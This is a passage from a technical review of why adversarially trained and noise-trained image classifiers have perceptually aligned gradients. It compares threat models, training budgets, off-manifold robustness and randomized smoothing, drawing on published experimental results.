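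The networks in the table were trained on one-step attacks. With multi-step attacks, the gradients of the L-infinity networks became less sparse, which the first-order argument does not predict. Adding the gradient norm directly to the loss, without any attack, did not produce structured gradients in these experiments. The formula may describe which way adversarial training pushes the gradient, but it doesn't fully describe the training.

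The effect of choosing among these threat models is easier to measure on a synthetic data set with known answers. Some regions of each image contain the features that distinguish the classes, while others only show where the object is. Gong and colleagues treated the location cues as background and measured what share of the pixels marked by the gradient were distinguishing. This precision was 16.2% for standard training, 30.8% for L-infinity training, 29.8% for the patch threat model and 31.3% for the elastic net. Adversarial training nearly doubled precision under all three threat models, which differed from one another by at most 1.5 percentage points. However, on a three-way score that also counted the location cues, all three adversarially trained networks had lower precision and recall than the standard network.

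### The norm used to make the picture

The ball that limits a large-perturbation image affects its appearance, even if the network stays the same. For $p$ greater than 1, the change that raises the target score fastest within an L-p ball has entries proportional to

$$\operatorname{sign}(g_i)\,|g_i|^{q-1},$$

where $g$ is now the gradient of that score. Take the gradient (0.9, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) again. In an L-infinity ball, all four pixels change equally. In an L2 ball, the first changes 9 times as much as each of the others, and in an L1.5 ball 81 times as much. In an L1 ball, only the first pixel changes. An L-infinity picture can therefore alter the background as strongly as the object, even if the gradient there is tiny. A real picture combines many steps, but the same tendency applies at each one.

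In *Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space*, Boreiko, Augustin and colleagues (2022) compared three norms for limiting changes to an image, using a single robust ImageNet network. They raised the probability of a target class within L1, L1.5 and L2 balls of radius 400, 50 and 12, respectively. Eighteen machine-learning researchers then judged the results for 94 images.

| Picture norm | Realistic | Meaningful features of the target class | Subtle but understandable |
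|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 23.5% | 37.5% | 34.7% |
| L1.5 | 38.2% | 63.1% | 49.1% |
| L2 | 33.8% | 64.0% | 41.5% |

The L1 pictures often had isolated pixels in unnatural colours, and the L2 pictures had changes across the background. The L1.5 pictures were a compromise, which participants rated as more realistic than the L2 pictures (p = 0.02) and more subtle, but no more meaningful. The small advantage in realism is uncertain because the test assumes independent answers, which is doubtful when the same 18 people rate many pictures. The gap between L1 and the other two norms is much larger, but the three budgets have no exact equivalence, so their sizes may account for part of it. All the pictures came from the same network, so a bad L1 picture is not enough to show that the network's gradients are badly aligned.

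In a similar procedure from neuroscience, McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025, *Targeted Perturbations Reveal Brain-Like Local Coding Axes*) fitted networks to brain scans and changed images to raise or lower the predicted response of a brain region. When they used an adversarially trained ResNet-50 and targeted a region that responds to faces, the changes made images look more or less face-like. Their sensitivity results held for both L2 and L-infinity attacks, but this comparison varied the norm of the attack, not the norm used in training.

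### Comparing training norms directly

Boreiko and colleagues also kept the picture norm fixed and varied the training. They scored the pictures with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), where lower is better. They averaged the FID for pictures that started from ordinary test images with the FID for pictures that started from unusual photographs outside the normal data, because the first score alone would favor networks whose pictures barely change. The ImageNet networks below are all ResNet-50s, some fine-tuned for one to three extra passes through the data.

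| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under L2 attack, budget 2 | FID, L1.5 pictures | FID, L2 pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.0% | 0.0% | 29.8 | 40.1 |
| L2, budget 3 | 57.9% | 45.7% | 16.4 | 15.6 |
| L-infinity, budget 4/255 | 62.4% | 18.3% | 23.8 | 22.0 |
| L2, then L1 and L-infinity | 57.5% | 44.6% | 14.8 | 15.5 |
| L-infinity, then L1 and L-infinity | 57.6% | 44.5% | 15.1 | 15.6 |
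| L2, then L1 | 56.9% | 40.3% | 16.3 | 19.0 |

The L-infinity network did better than the standard network but clearly worse than the L2 network. Most of its gap with the L2 network came from the unusual photographs. For L2 pictures that started from ordinary test images, the two robust networks were close, at 9.1 for L-infinity and 8.4 for L2.

The CIFAR-10 results are similar. Five networks trained with L2 budgets from 0.1 to 1 had average FIDs between 31.4 and 34.3 on L2 pictures, while an L-infinity network with a budget of 8/255 had 40.5. The gap was larger on L1.5 pictures. The L-infinity network's clean accuracy of 82.8% was between those of the L2 networks with budgets of 0.75 and 1, so an unusually large loss of accuracy does not explain the result.

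The comparison is still biased. Boreiko and colleagues made all these pictures in L1.5 and L2 balls, which allow concentrated changes that L-infinity training does not cover. On ImageNet, for example, a corner of the L-infinity ball of radius 4/255 is about 6.1 from the center in L2 distance, yet the L-infinity network classified only 18.3% of images correctly under an L2 attack of radius 2. Its pictures may look worse because the search finds changes that still fool this network. Scoring both kinds of network on L-infinity pictures would test this explanation. Tsipras and colleagues made such pictures but did not score them.

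The ImageNet results fit the explanation well, since ranking the six networks by accuracy under an L1.5 attack gives the same order as ranking them by FID on L1.5 pictures. Robustness to the kind of change allowed in the picture may therefore matter more than the training norm. But six networks are little evidence, especially when three are fine-tuned versions of two others. Robustness is also not enough on its own. Fine-tuning a CIFAR-10 network on several norms slightly lowered its accuracy under an L2 attack, from 81.7% to 79.2%, but improved its FID on L2 pictures from 34.9 to 26.7.

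### L1 training and several norms at once

Boreiko and colleagues compared seven small CIFAR-10 networks, including L1, L2 and L-infinity ones, and judged the L1 network's pictures to be the best. The first-order argument might suggest the opposite, because L1 training penalises only the largest entry of the gradient and so favours spreading it out, which could make gradients more diffuse and less readable. The scores do not fully support Boreiko and colleagues' judgement. On L1.5 pictures, the L1 network and the L2 network trained at a budget of 0.5 both scored 31.2. On L2 pictures, the L1 network scored 34.4, slightly worse than every L2 network. On ImageNet, one pass of L1 fine-tuning made the L2 network's L2 pictures worse and left its L1.5 pictures about the same.

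Training against several norms has stronger support. Fine-tuning the L-infinity ImageNet network for a single pass on L1 and L-infinity attacks lowered its FID on L2 pictures from 22.0 to 15.6, matching the L2 network. Its accuracy under the L2 attack rose from 18.3% to 44.5%, although the fine-tuning included no L2 attacks. The effect of L-infinity training on the network's gradients was therefore easy to change. These experiments measure only the generative effect, so they do not show whether the same fine-tuning would also make a single displayed gradient cleaner.

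### Perceptual threat models

Tsipras and colleagues suggested that adversarial training might give more human-aligned gradients if the set of allowed changes better reflected human perception. Researchers have defined many sets besides L-p balls. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*, a review by Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020), lists sets based on measures of perceptibility, distances along the set of realistic images, and Wasserstein distances, which measure how much brightness must move, and how far, to turn one image into another.

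In *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020) trained networks against changes with a small LPIPS distance from the original image, a set they argue closely approximates all the changes that people cannot see. If training on a set closer to human perception improved alignment, such a network should have especially well-aligned gradients. Boreiko and colleagues included one in their CIFAR-10 comparison and found strong artefacts in its large-perturbation images. Its FID scores did not reflect these artefacts. They averaged 33.9 on L2 pictures, slightly better than the 34.9 of an L2 network whose pictures Boreiko and colleagues ranked among the best. The two networks also differ in architecture and training data, so this is a single discouraging case and not a controlled test.

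A possible explanation follows from the dual-norm argument. For small changes, the squared distance between two images in a network's activations is approximately $\delta^\top G \delta$, where the matrix $G$ describes how strongly the activations respond to each direction of change. If $G$ is invertible, training against changes with a distance of at most $\epsilon$ penalises

$$\epsilon \sqrt{g^\top G^{-1} g}.$$

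The penalty is small in directions that strongly change the activations. If the distance comes from a standard network, those directions can include the noise-like patterns that fool that network, and the new classifier can keep large gradients there. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* raises a related objection to distances based on standard networks, and gets smoother transitions between generated images with its robust alternative. It compares two architectures as the source of the distance, but both were adversarially trained with an L2 budget of 3, so it provides no evidence about the effect of the training norm.

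Gong and colleagues accounted for human perception more directly by using maps of where experts looked when identifying birds. They weighted an L2 perturbation so that training reduced the gradient in regions the experts ignored and encouraged it where they looked. The overlap between the top 5% of pixels in the gradient and in the gaze maps rose from 33.4% to 50.6%, while accuracy fell from 67.6% to 65.0%. The threat model can thus control where the gradient is large. But the training used the gaze maps, so the result does not show that robustness alone leads to human-like attention.

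### Spatial threat models

An attacker could also shift, rotate or slightly warp an image. Tsipras and colleagues mention such changes but tested only L-p balls, and the comparisons by Boreiko and colleagues include no network trained against them. Whether such training aligns gradients is an open question in this line of work, but a first-order calculation gives some reason to doubt that it does.

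Consider a greyscale image with brightness $x(u)$ at position $u$. Moving the whole image by a small vector $t$ changes the brightness by about $-t \cdot \nabla_u x(u)$, where $\nabla_u x$ is the slope of the brightness across the image. If $t$ has length at most $\tau$, the largest rise in the loss is approximately

$$\tau \left\| \sum_u g(u)\, \nabla_u x(u) \right\|_2.$$

This expression depends on only two sums, one horizontal and one vertical, so a gradient over thousands of pixels can make both zero and still look like static.

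If every pixel can move separately by up to $\tau$, the penalty becomes

$$\tau \sum_u |g(u)|\, \|\nabla_u x(u)\|_2.$$

This is an L1 penalty weighted by the strength of the image's edges, so it is zero in flat regions. Training against such warps could therefore push the gradient away from edges, unlike in L2 and L-infinity networks, whose gradients look like line drawings. Requiring neighbouring pixels to move together would weaken this effect, and the approximation would not hold for larger movements.

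## How large must the training perturbation be?

A small training perturbation is enough to make gradients look aligned. On CIFAR-10, training against changes of one brightness level per pixel value has this effect. Measured alignment improves as the perturbation grows, then declines along with the network's accuracy.

### Small budgets on CIFAR-10

*On the Benefits of Models with Perceptually-Aligned Gradients* (Aggarwal, Sinha and colleagues, 2020) trained a WideResNet-28-10 at each of four L-infinity budgets and measured accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack.

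| Training budget | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack, 4/255 | Accuracy under attack, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (standard) | 90.88% | 0.01% | 0.00% |
| 1/255 | 90.95% | 34.33% | 4.53% |
| 2/255 | 90.88% | 50.76% | 14.41% |
| 4/255 | 89.79% | 61.28% | 27.30% |
| 8/255 | 87.25% | 73.99% | 47.37% |

On visual inspection, the gradients of all four adversarially trained networks matched the object in the photograph, while the standard network's looked noisy. The researchers also made large-perturbation images by increasing the loss within an L-infinity ball of radius 32/255, which is 32 times the smallest perturbation bound used in training. The adversarially trained networks' images often came to resemble another class, such as a cat turning into a dog or a truck into a car, while the standard network's images only gained noise.

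Aggarwal and colleagues conclude that networks without high robustness can have aligned gradients. That is true if robustness means accuracy under an 8/255 attack, but such an attack is eight times as large as any perturbation used to train the 1/255 network. At 4/255, that network correctly classified about a third of the images, while the standard network classified almost none. The 1/255 network is robust within a small radius, so the result doesn't show that gradients can align without robustness.

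The smallest budget, 1/255, is also larger than it sounds. The corners of its L-infinity ball are at an L2 distance of 0.22 from the center, about two-thirds of the L2 budget of 0.314 that Tsipras and colleagues used on CIFAR-10. Aggarwal and colleagues trained no models with budgets between zero and 1/255, so their experiments don't show where the effect begins.

Gradient alignment does not appear to reduce clean accuracy at training perturbations of 1/255 and 2/255, but the baseline was weak. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) reports 94.78% accuracy for a standard network of the same design. A better-trained baseline might have revealed a drop in accuracy.

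### Locating birds

Aggarwal and colleagues expected networks with aligned gradients and high accuracy to be good at locating objects. They tested this on CUB, a bird photograph dataset, with ResNet-50s trained only on species labels. Each network had to produce a box around the bird, which counted as correct if its intersection over union with the true box exceeded 0.5. The paper does not state the norm of the training budgets.

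| Training budget | Correct box, species given | Correct box and species | Correct species |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (standard) | 60.4% | 50.0% | 81.1% |
| 0.5 | 77.9% | 61.0% | 78.7% |
| 1 | 74.6% | 55.9% | 75.9% |
| 2 | 69.9% | 50.1% | 70.0% |

The smallest training perturbation gave the best bounding boxes and came close to a method designed for this task, which got both the box and the species right 62.3% of the time. Adversarial training helped these networks locate the bird.

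The connection to input gradients is less clear. Aggarwal and colleagues don't explain how they obtained the heat maps behind the boxes. Most earlier methods they cite use class activation maps, which show where a late layer's activations support a class. Computing these maps involves no derivative with respect to the pixels, so if Aggarwal and colleagues used them too, the result concerns the network's internal features. Even if they used input gradients, a blurry gradient could work as well as a detailed one, because a box needs only the rough extent of the bird.

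The decline from 77.9% to 69.9% also does not show that gradients get worse between budgets of 0.5 and 2. The networks also became worse at recognising species, which could have made their heat maps less precise.

A similar peak appeared when Aggarwal and colleagues trained networks on photographs of house numbers and tested them on MNIST digits. Accuracy on MNIST was 54.0% after standard training. After adversarial training, it was 76.0% with a budget of 1/255, 77.3% with 4/255 and 69.3% with 8/255. This suggests that mild adversarial training produces features that transfer well, but training on noisy images raised accuracy almost as much, to 74.7%. Neither result is a measurement of gradients.

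### Relative off-manifold robustness

Srinivas and colleagues covered a wider range of training strengths and proposed a geometric account of what changes. They assume that realistic images form a smooth surface, or manifold, with far fewer dimensions than the space of all possible pixel values. At an image $x$, a small change can run along this surface, as when an object changes shape slightly, or leave it at right angles, as most static does. Let $P$ be the matrix that keeps only the part of a change that runs along the surface, and let $P^\perp = I - P$ keep the rest. For a network output $f$ and random Gaussian noise $u$, the network is off-manifold robust to degree $\rho$ if

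$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x + P^\perp u) - f(x))^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x + u) - f(x))^2\big]} \le \rho.$$

The measure is the output's average squared response to the off-manifold part of the noise, divided by its average squared response to all of the noise. A network can therefore become more off-manifold robust by this measure without becoming less sensitive overall.

The definition has a direct link to gradients. If the noise is small and $g$ is the gradient of $f$, then $f(x+u) - f(x)$ is approximately $g \cdot u$, whose average square is $\sigma^2 \|g\|^2$ for noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. Doing the same for the numerator turns the ratio into

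$$\frac{\|P^\perp g\|^2}{\|g\|^2},$$

the share of the gradient's squared length that points off the manifold. For small noise, off-manifold robustness and a gradient that lies along the manifold are therefore the same property. The equivalence cannot by itself explain why robust networks have aligned gradients. The explanation also requires that robust training produces this property, and that people recognise gradients which have it.

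Srinivas and colleagues expect aligned gradients to lie on a narrower surface, the signal manifold, which leaves out parts of the image that are independent of the label. If the task were to tell cats from dogs on interchangeable backgrounds, the animal would be the signal and the background a distractor. The ideal classifier's gradient is zero on the distractor, because whatever the classes share cancels out. Nobody knows the signal manifold for CIFAR-10, so their measurements on that dataset use the manifold of whole images.

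To estimate that manifold, Srinivas and colleagues trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses each image into 128 numbers and reconstructs it. Changing these numbers moves the reconstruction in directions that span a 128-dimensional tangent space at each image. They chose this dimension themselves, and Salvatore and colleagues estimate that the natural images of one CIFAR-10 class have only about 20 dimensions, so some directions that count as on-manifold may not lead to realistic images.

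### Three regimes

Srinivas and colleagues trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 at many strengths, with ten random seeds per setting. They perturbed test images by a fixed amount along or off the estimated manifold and measured how much the outputs changed. They also measured the LPIPS similarity between the networks' gradients and the score from a diffusion model. The results passed through three regimes as L2 adversarial training became stronger.

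| Regime | Off-manifold sensitivity | On-manifold sensitivity | Accuracy | Similarity to the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak robustness | High, but falling | Roughly constant | High | Low, but rising |
| Bayes-aligned robustness | Below on-manifold sensitivity | Still roughly constant | Still high | Around its peak |
| Excessive robustness | Low | Falling | Falling steeply | Falling |

With little or no robust training, networks were more sensitive to off-manifold changes than to on-manifold changes of the same size. Stronger training reduced the off-manifold sensitivity first. Once this fell below the on-manifold sensitivity, the gradients became recognisable while the network remained accurate. Even stronger training made the network insensitive to on-manifold changes too, including those that turn one class into another, and accuracy fell and the gradients stopped resembling the score.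 Randomized smoothing and a penalty on the gradient's size showed the same pattern.

Where the two sensitivities cross, the network responds equally to small on-manifold and off-manifold changes of the same length, so its gradient is spread evenly over all dimensions. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 dimensions, of which 2,944 are off the estimated manifold, so about 96% of the gradient's squared length is still off the manifold at the crossing. Past the crossing, a larger share of the gradient lies on the manifold than would for a random direction, but most of it may still lie off the manifold.

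"Bayes-aligned" means resembling the Bayes-optimal, or ideal, classifier. Nobody can compute that classifier for photographs, so Srinivas and colleagues inferred the resemblance from high accuracy, relative off-manifold robustness and similarity to the score.

For the CIFAR-10 similarity curves, Srinivas and colleagues added up the gradients of all ten class scores and compared the sum with the score of images in general. A pattern shared by all ten gradients could therefore raise the similarity even though it has no effect on the network's decisions. When they repeated the comparison with the gradient of a single class and a class-conditional diffusion model, the curves looked much the same, which makes it less likely that the sum produced the rise and fall.

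Similarity also rose and then fell for ResNet-18s that they trained on ImageNet-64, where the most strongly trained networks lost accuracy as well. On full-size ImageNet, they used existing robust networks and saw only the rise. They didn't train excessively robust networks at that size, so their results don't show whether similarity would eventually fall there too. The full-size measurement is also cruder because they shrank the photographs to 64 by 64 pixels before estimating the score.

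### Why alignment might rise and then fall

Srinivas and colleagues explain the order of events by the costs of reducing each kind of sensitivity. The squared length of a gradient is the sum of its on-manifold and off-manifold parts:

$$\|g\|^2 = \|Pg\|^2 + \|P^\perp g\|^2.$$

A penalty on the whole gradient treats its on-manifold and off-manifold parts equally, but the classification loss does not. Training images lie on the manifold, and the network must respond to some changes along it to tell the classes apart. It can lose its sensitivity to off-manifold changes and still classify every clean training image as well as before. Training should therefore remove the off-manifold part first, and start on the on-manifold part only when the demand for robustness outweighs the loss of accuracy. This explanation matches the curves, but it assumes that a network can adjust the two parts independently,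 and Srinivas and colleagues acknowledge that they have no rigorous proof.

Another derivation connects the rise to the distance between classes. Bigolin Lanfredi, Schroeder and Tasdizen (2020), in *Quantifying the Preferential Direction of the Model Gradient in Adversarial Training*, considered an image $x_i$ of one class and an image $x_j$ of another. Suppose that the classifier is linear around both and that the nearest decision boundary to each is the one between their two classes. Let $r(x)$ be the L2 distance from an image to that boundary, counted as negative if the image is misclassified. Then

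$$r(x_i) + r(x_j) = \|x_j - x_i\| \cos\varphi,$$

where $\varphi$ is the angle between the line from $x_i$ to $x_j$ and the gradient of $z_j - z_i$. The two images are a fixed distance apart, so the only way to increase their combined robustness is to turn the gradient towards the line that joins them. If that line shows what distinguishes the classes, the gradient will come to show it too.

The equation also implies that, even with perfect alignment, the two distances add up to no more than the distance between the images, so the classifier cannot protect both beyond half of it. Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues tested this on two classes that lie on concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3. The best possible boundary is 0.15 from every point. The theory predicts that average robustness divided by average cosine should also be 0.15, and they measured 0.148 to 0.151. An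 L2 training budget above 0.15 would be too large for any classifier to meet, because the attacker could move points of both classes to the same place. The derivation does not predict what the gradient would look like with such a budget.

For real images, Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues used a generative network to estimate the nearest image of another class. They then measured the cosine between the gradient and the change needed to reach that image. They trained five networks at each of six or seven L-infinity budgets. The correlation between average cosine and robustness was 0.996 on CIFAR-10, 0.897 on MNIST and only 0.280 on chest X-rays of people with and without lung disease.

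The CIFAR-10 correlation appears to show alignment rising steadily with measured robustness, but it doesn't relate alignment to the training budget. Robustness here is the attack size at which accuracy drops to 50%. An excessive training budget lowers clean accuracy and therefore this measure, so alignment could also fall at such budgets without weakening the correlation. The cosines were also tiny. In the main CIFAR-10 comparison, the average was 0.008 after standard training and 0.041 after adversarial training, so even after adversarial training the gradient was almost at right angles to the estimated change.

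### Gradual or immediate?

Aggarwal and colleagues saw aligned gradients at the smallest budget they tried, while Srinivas and colleagues measured a gradual rise. These findings are compatible because a viewer judging only whether an object is visible may say yes once the gradient crosses some threshold, and LPIPS scores can keep improving beyond it. The smallest budget Aggarwal and colleagues tried may also lie well up the rising part of the curve, and their largest, 8/255, may be too small to reach the part where alignment falls.

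The CIFAR-10 cosines support the view that alignment begins at small perturbations. The adversarially trained network with a cosine of 0.041 had a budget of 0.01 on a pixel scale from −1 to 1, or about 1.3 brightness levels. Its cosine was about five times that of the standard network, though both were small. The large-perturbation images of Boreiko and colleagues also changed little in quality between L2 budgets of 0.1 and 1. But no experiment has applied both tests to the same networks, and Srinivas and colleagues used L2 training where Aggarwal and colleagues used L-infinity. The tests would conflict only if people could easily recognise a network's gradient but it was no more similar to the score than a standard network's.

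Recent gradient images from face classifiers are consistent with a visual threshold. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* compares two strengths of adversarial training, which reduced test accuracy on one data set from 94.3% to 92.8% and 89.1%. Facial features were clear in the gradients of both robust networks. The gradients were rescaled and judged by eye, so the comparison cannot show whether one strength gave better alignment.

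*Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) uses "gradient alignment" to mean the cosine between successive gradients early in a PGD attack, which measures how straight the attack's path is. It reports 0.758 for a network trained with a budget of 0.1 and 0.198 for one trained with 0.2. This drop doesn't show that perceptual alignment falls, because a gradient could point steadily in one direction without looking like anything to a person.

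### What viewers see

Testing images on human participants relies less on the researcher's own judgement. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, used ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet with L2 perturbation budgets of 1, 3 and 10, plus a standard ResNet-50. They followed each network's gradients to change photographs of animals, either away from the correct category or towards a chosen one. People recruited online saw each picture for a fifth of a second and picked one of nine categories.

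When pictures were changed within a budget of 30, using the network trained with a budget of 3, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original category. When the pictures were changed toward a particular category, people chose it about 60% of the time, against 11% by chance. Random changes of the same size rarely affect what people see, and changes made with the standard network had almost no effect, so the robust network's changes were in directions that matter to human perception.

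The training budget made a clear difference. The budget-1 network had a much weaker effect on viewers than the budget-3 network. The budget-10 network worked well but needed slightly larger changes, with a picture budget of 11 to raise the chance of the target answer above 10%, compared with 9 for the budget-3 network. Gaziv and colleagues give 196 for the budget-1 network, but this figure is doubtful because they describe a search only up to 30.

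These results are consistent with a rise followed by a slight fall, though three budgets are too few to locate a peak. They also suggest that gradients can look aligned at a small budget but affect viewers less than their appearance implies. An L2 budget of 1, spread evenly over a 224-by-224 image, is about 0.7 brightness levels per pixel value. This is close to the smallest budget of Aggarwal and colleagues, though the comparison is rough because the image sizes and norms differ. Gaziv and colleagues also found that networks trained with L-infinity budgets were much less effective than those trained with L2 budgets at steering people towards a chosen category.

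The starting image matters as well. Salvatore and colleagues tested 18 CIFAR-10 networks, most of them robust, by starting from random noise and raising the probability of a class until it passed 90%. Starting from noise removes any help from a photograph's existing shapes. A network with 43.2% robust accuracy at 8/255 produced only unrecognisable images. One with 60.0% produced a recognisable dog and horse, and one with 71.1% produced a recognisable horse, dog and deer, but most classes still looked like noise.

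By this standard, even the network that Aggarwal and colleagues trained at 8/255 might fail, since its robust accuracy was 47.4% under a weaker attack. Gaziv and colleagues also started from noise, and people chose the target category 70% of the time, although the pictures were often unconvincing for some categories. Viewers had only nine answers to choose from, so a few suggestive shapes can be enough to identify the right one.

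The 18 networks differ in architecture, data and training method, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the budget. They also come from a public leaderboard of networks with high robust accuracy, which is unlikely to include networks trained with budgets so large that their accuracy collapsed. This selection could explain why the comparison doesn't show the decline that Srinivas and colleagues found.

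## Do training with noise and randomized smoothing produce aligned gradients?

Networks trained on images with added random noise can have perceptually aligned gradients, even though their training includes no search for worst-case perturbations. Averaging over noise after training makes the gradients look cleaner, but existing experiments don't establish how much it helps when the gradients are used to generate images.

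### Three uses of noise

Noise augmentation changes the network's weights. It replaces the worst-case perturbation of adversarial training with a random one:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\, \mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)} \big[ L(\theta, x+\varepsilon, y) \big].$$

A network trained with noise classifies a test image in the usual single pass. Randomized smoothing changes the network's predictions but not its weights, while SmoothGrad changes only the saliency map.

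Srinivas and colleagues call one of their training methods randomized smoothing, but its loss function is the one above, so it is noise augmentation. They describe taking the gradients of the network's logits directly, without averaging over noisy copies of the input. The smoothed networks of Kaur and colleagues combine noise augmentation with averaging.

### The smoothed classifier and its guarantee

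Let $f(x)$ be the class probabilities from an ordinary network, called the base network. The smoothed classifier is

$$\hat f_\sigma(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)}[f(x+\varepsilon)],$$

and it predicts the class with the highest average. In another version, each noisy copy casts one vote for a class.

Averaging over Gaussian noise limits how fast the output can change. Let $\Phi$ be the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For any function with values between 0 and 1, $\Phi^{-1}$ of its Gaussian average changes by at most $\|\delta\|_2/\sigma$ when the image changes by $\delta$. Suppose the leading class has an average of $p_A$ and the runner-up $p_B$. On this transformed scale, the leader can fall by $\|\delta\|_2/\sigma$ at most, and the runner-up can rise by the same amount. The prediction therefore stays the same as long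 as

$$\|\delta\|_2 < \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big).$$

With $\sigma = 0.5$ and averages of 0.9 and 0.1, the guaranteed radius is 0.64. In practice, the averages must be estimated from samples, so the guarantee holds with high probability. Unlike robust accuracy under PGD, the guarantee does not depend on how good an attack is.

The same limit applies to gradients. The gradient of an averaged probability has length at most $1/(\sigma\sqrt{2\pi})$, or about 0.8 for $\sigma = 0.5$. This bound restricts the gradient's length but not its direction, so the guarantee alone does not explain why the gradient should look like an object.

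### The gradient of a smoothed classifier

The smoothed output at $x$ weights the base network's output at every other image by a Gaussian centred on $x$. Moving $x$ moves only the Gaussian, so one can differentiate the Gaussian and leave $f$ alone:

$$\nabla_x \hat f_{\sigma,c}(x) = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\, \mathbb{E}\big[f_c(x+\varepsilon)\, \varepsilon\big].$$

The gradient is a weighted average of noise patterns, with more weight on a pattern if adding it to the image gives class $c$ a higher probability. The formula works even when $f$ has no useful derivative, as when it outputs only a class label for each noisy copy.

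For a network with ordinary gradients, integration by parts turns this into $\mathbb{E}[\nabla_x f_c(x+\varepsilon)]$, the average gradient over noisy copies. The two formulas are equal, but estimating them from samples gives very different errors. Take a linear score $a + w \cdot \varepsilon$, whose true gradient is $w$. A single ordinary gradient is exactly $w$. The estimate from a single noise pattern has an expected squared error of

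$$\frac{d\,a^2}{\sigma^2} + (d+1)\,\|w\|^2.$$

Even with $a = 0$, a 224-by-224 colour image would need about 150,000 samples to bring the error down to the length of the gradient. A real network's ordinary gradients differ from one noisy copy to the next, but averaging a few dozen is usually enough for a picture.

### Large-perturbation images from smoothed networks

Kaur and colleagues used an ImageNet ResNet-50 trained with noise augmentation and smoothed it with $\sigma = 0.5$, for pixel values between 0 and 1. They took 300 PGD steps towards a target class, averaging the gradients of 20 noisy copies at each step, and kept the result within an L2 distance of 40 from the starting image. The noise added to each copy has a typical L2 norm of $0.5\sqrt{150{,}528} \approx 194$, almost five times that limit.

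The pictures took on features of the target class, like those from an adversarially trained network and unlike those from a standard one. Starting from blurry seeds also worked, but the results often lacked overall coherence. For example, one picture of a solar dish contained several overlapping dishes. All these comparisons were made by eye.

With noise of $\sigma = 0.25$, features of the target class were scattered across the image, while at $\sigma = 1$ the search tended to produce one coherent object. This may be because a network that has to classify very noisy images cannot rely on small, faint details, so its gradients should favour larger structures. To tell two equally likely patterns apart in Gaussian noise with 95% accuracy, the L2 distance between them must be at least $3.29\sigma$. If they differ by 0.1 in every value of a square patch, the patch must be about 5 pixels wide at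 $\sigma = 0.25$ and 19 pixels wide at $\sigma = 1$.

Kaur and colleagues maximised the average logit of the target class, not its average probability, so they followed the SmoothGrad gradient of a noise-trained network. This differs slightly from the gradient of the classifier with the guarantee. Their images may therefore include patterns that all the class gradients share and that do not affect the decision.

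They also tried the cross-entropy loss of the averaged probabilities, and those pictures resembled the target less. If $p_k$ is the target's probability in noisy copy $k$, that loss leads the search along

$$\nabla_x \log\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^N p_k\Big) = \frac{\sum_k p_k \nabla_x \log p_k}{\sum_k p_k}.$$

Copies that the network already scores as more like the target get more weight, so a few of them can dominate the average and make it noisier than one would expect from 20 samples. However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of the loss, because the cross-entropy search also used a step size of 2.0 instead of 0.7.

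Kaur and colleagues then replaced the base network with one from SmoothAdv, a method that adversarially trains the smoothed classifier. SmoothAdv gives much higher certified accuracy, the share of images classified correctly with a guarantee that holds within a given radius. Despite this gain in robustness, the pictures looked only about as good as before, so adversarial training is unnecessary for the generative effect.

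### Is noise training enough without averaging?

Smilkov and colleagues trained networks with and without noise, on MNIST and on ImageNet with the Inception architecture, and displayed class gradients with and without averaging. Training with noise and averaging at display time each made the images clearer, and the combination looked best. This is the right comparison for a displayed gradient, but they judged the images by eye and did not measure robustness.

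On CIFAR-10, Srinivas and colleagues found numerical evidence that training with noise is enough to align a single gradient, without any averaging. As the noise level increased, the similarity between their noise-trained ResNet-18s' gradients and the score rose and then fell, as it did for their adversarially trained models. They did not test whether following these gradients would produce recognisable images.

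Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, also attribute the alignment to the training. They cite an experiment in which Kaur and colleagues varied the number of noisy copies per step from 1 to 75. Using more than 20 made little difference, and even a single copy gave recognisable pictures, though they were less developed (a terrier had fewer ears, for instance). Pang and colleagues reason that one copy involves no averaging, so the alignment must come from the network's weights.

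This doesn't quite follow, because a large-perturbation image adds up the gradients from 300 steps. If the search draws new noise at every step, even one noisy copy per step gives 300 noisy gradients, and much of their random variation cancels. The experiment also lacks a control, because Kaur and colleagues followed the standard network's gradient without noise instead of running the same noisy search on it. Displaying one gradient from one noisy copy would test Pang and colleagues' claim more cleanly.

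### Is averaging enough without noise training?

SmoothGrad shows that averaging gradients over noisy copies of an image can make a standard network's gradient much easier to read. Smilkov and colleagues got the best balance between sharpness and structure with noise of 10 to 20% of the pixel range, though the best level varied between images. The improvement was greatest for objects against a uniform background. Part of the clarity comes from how they displayed the ImageNet gradients, since they plotted absolute values and capped the largest ones at the 99th percentile.

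Using the averaged outputs to predict would make the picture faithful, but for a standard network this tends to ruin the classifier. Salman, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Denoised Smoothing*, compared three ways of smoothing a ResNet-50 on ImageNet:

| Base classifier | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy at L2 radius 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 12% | 4% |
| Standard, with a denoiser in front | 60% | 33% |
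| Trained with noise augmentation | 70% | 52% |

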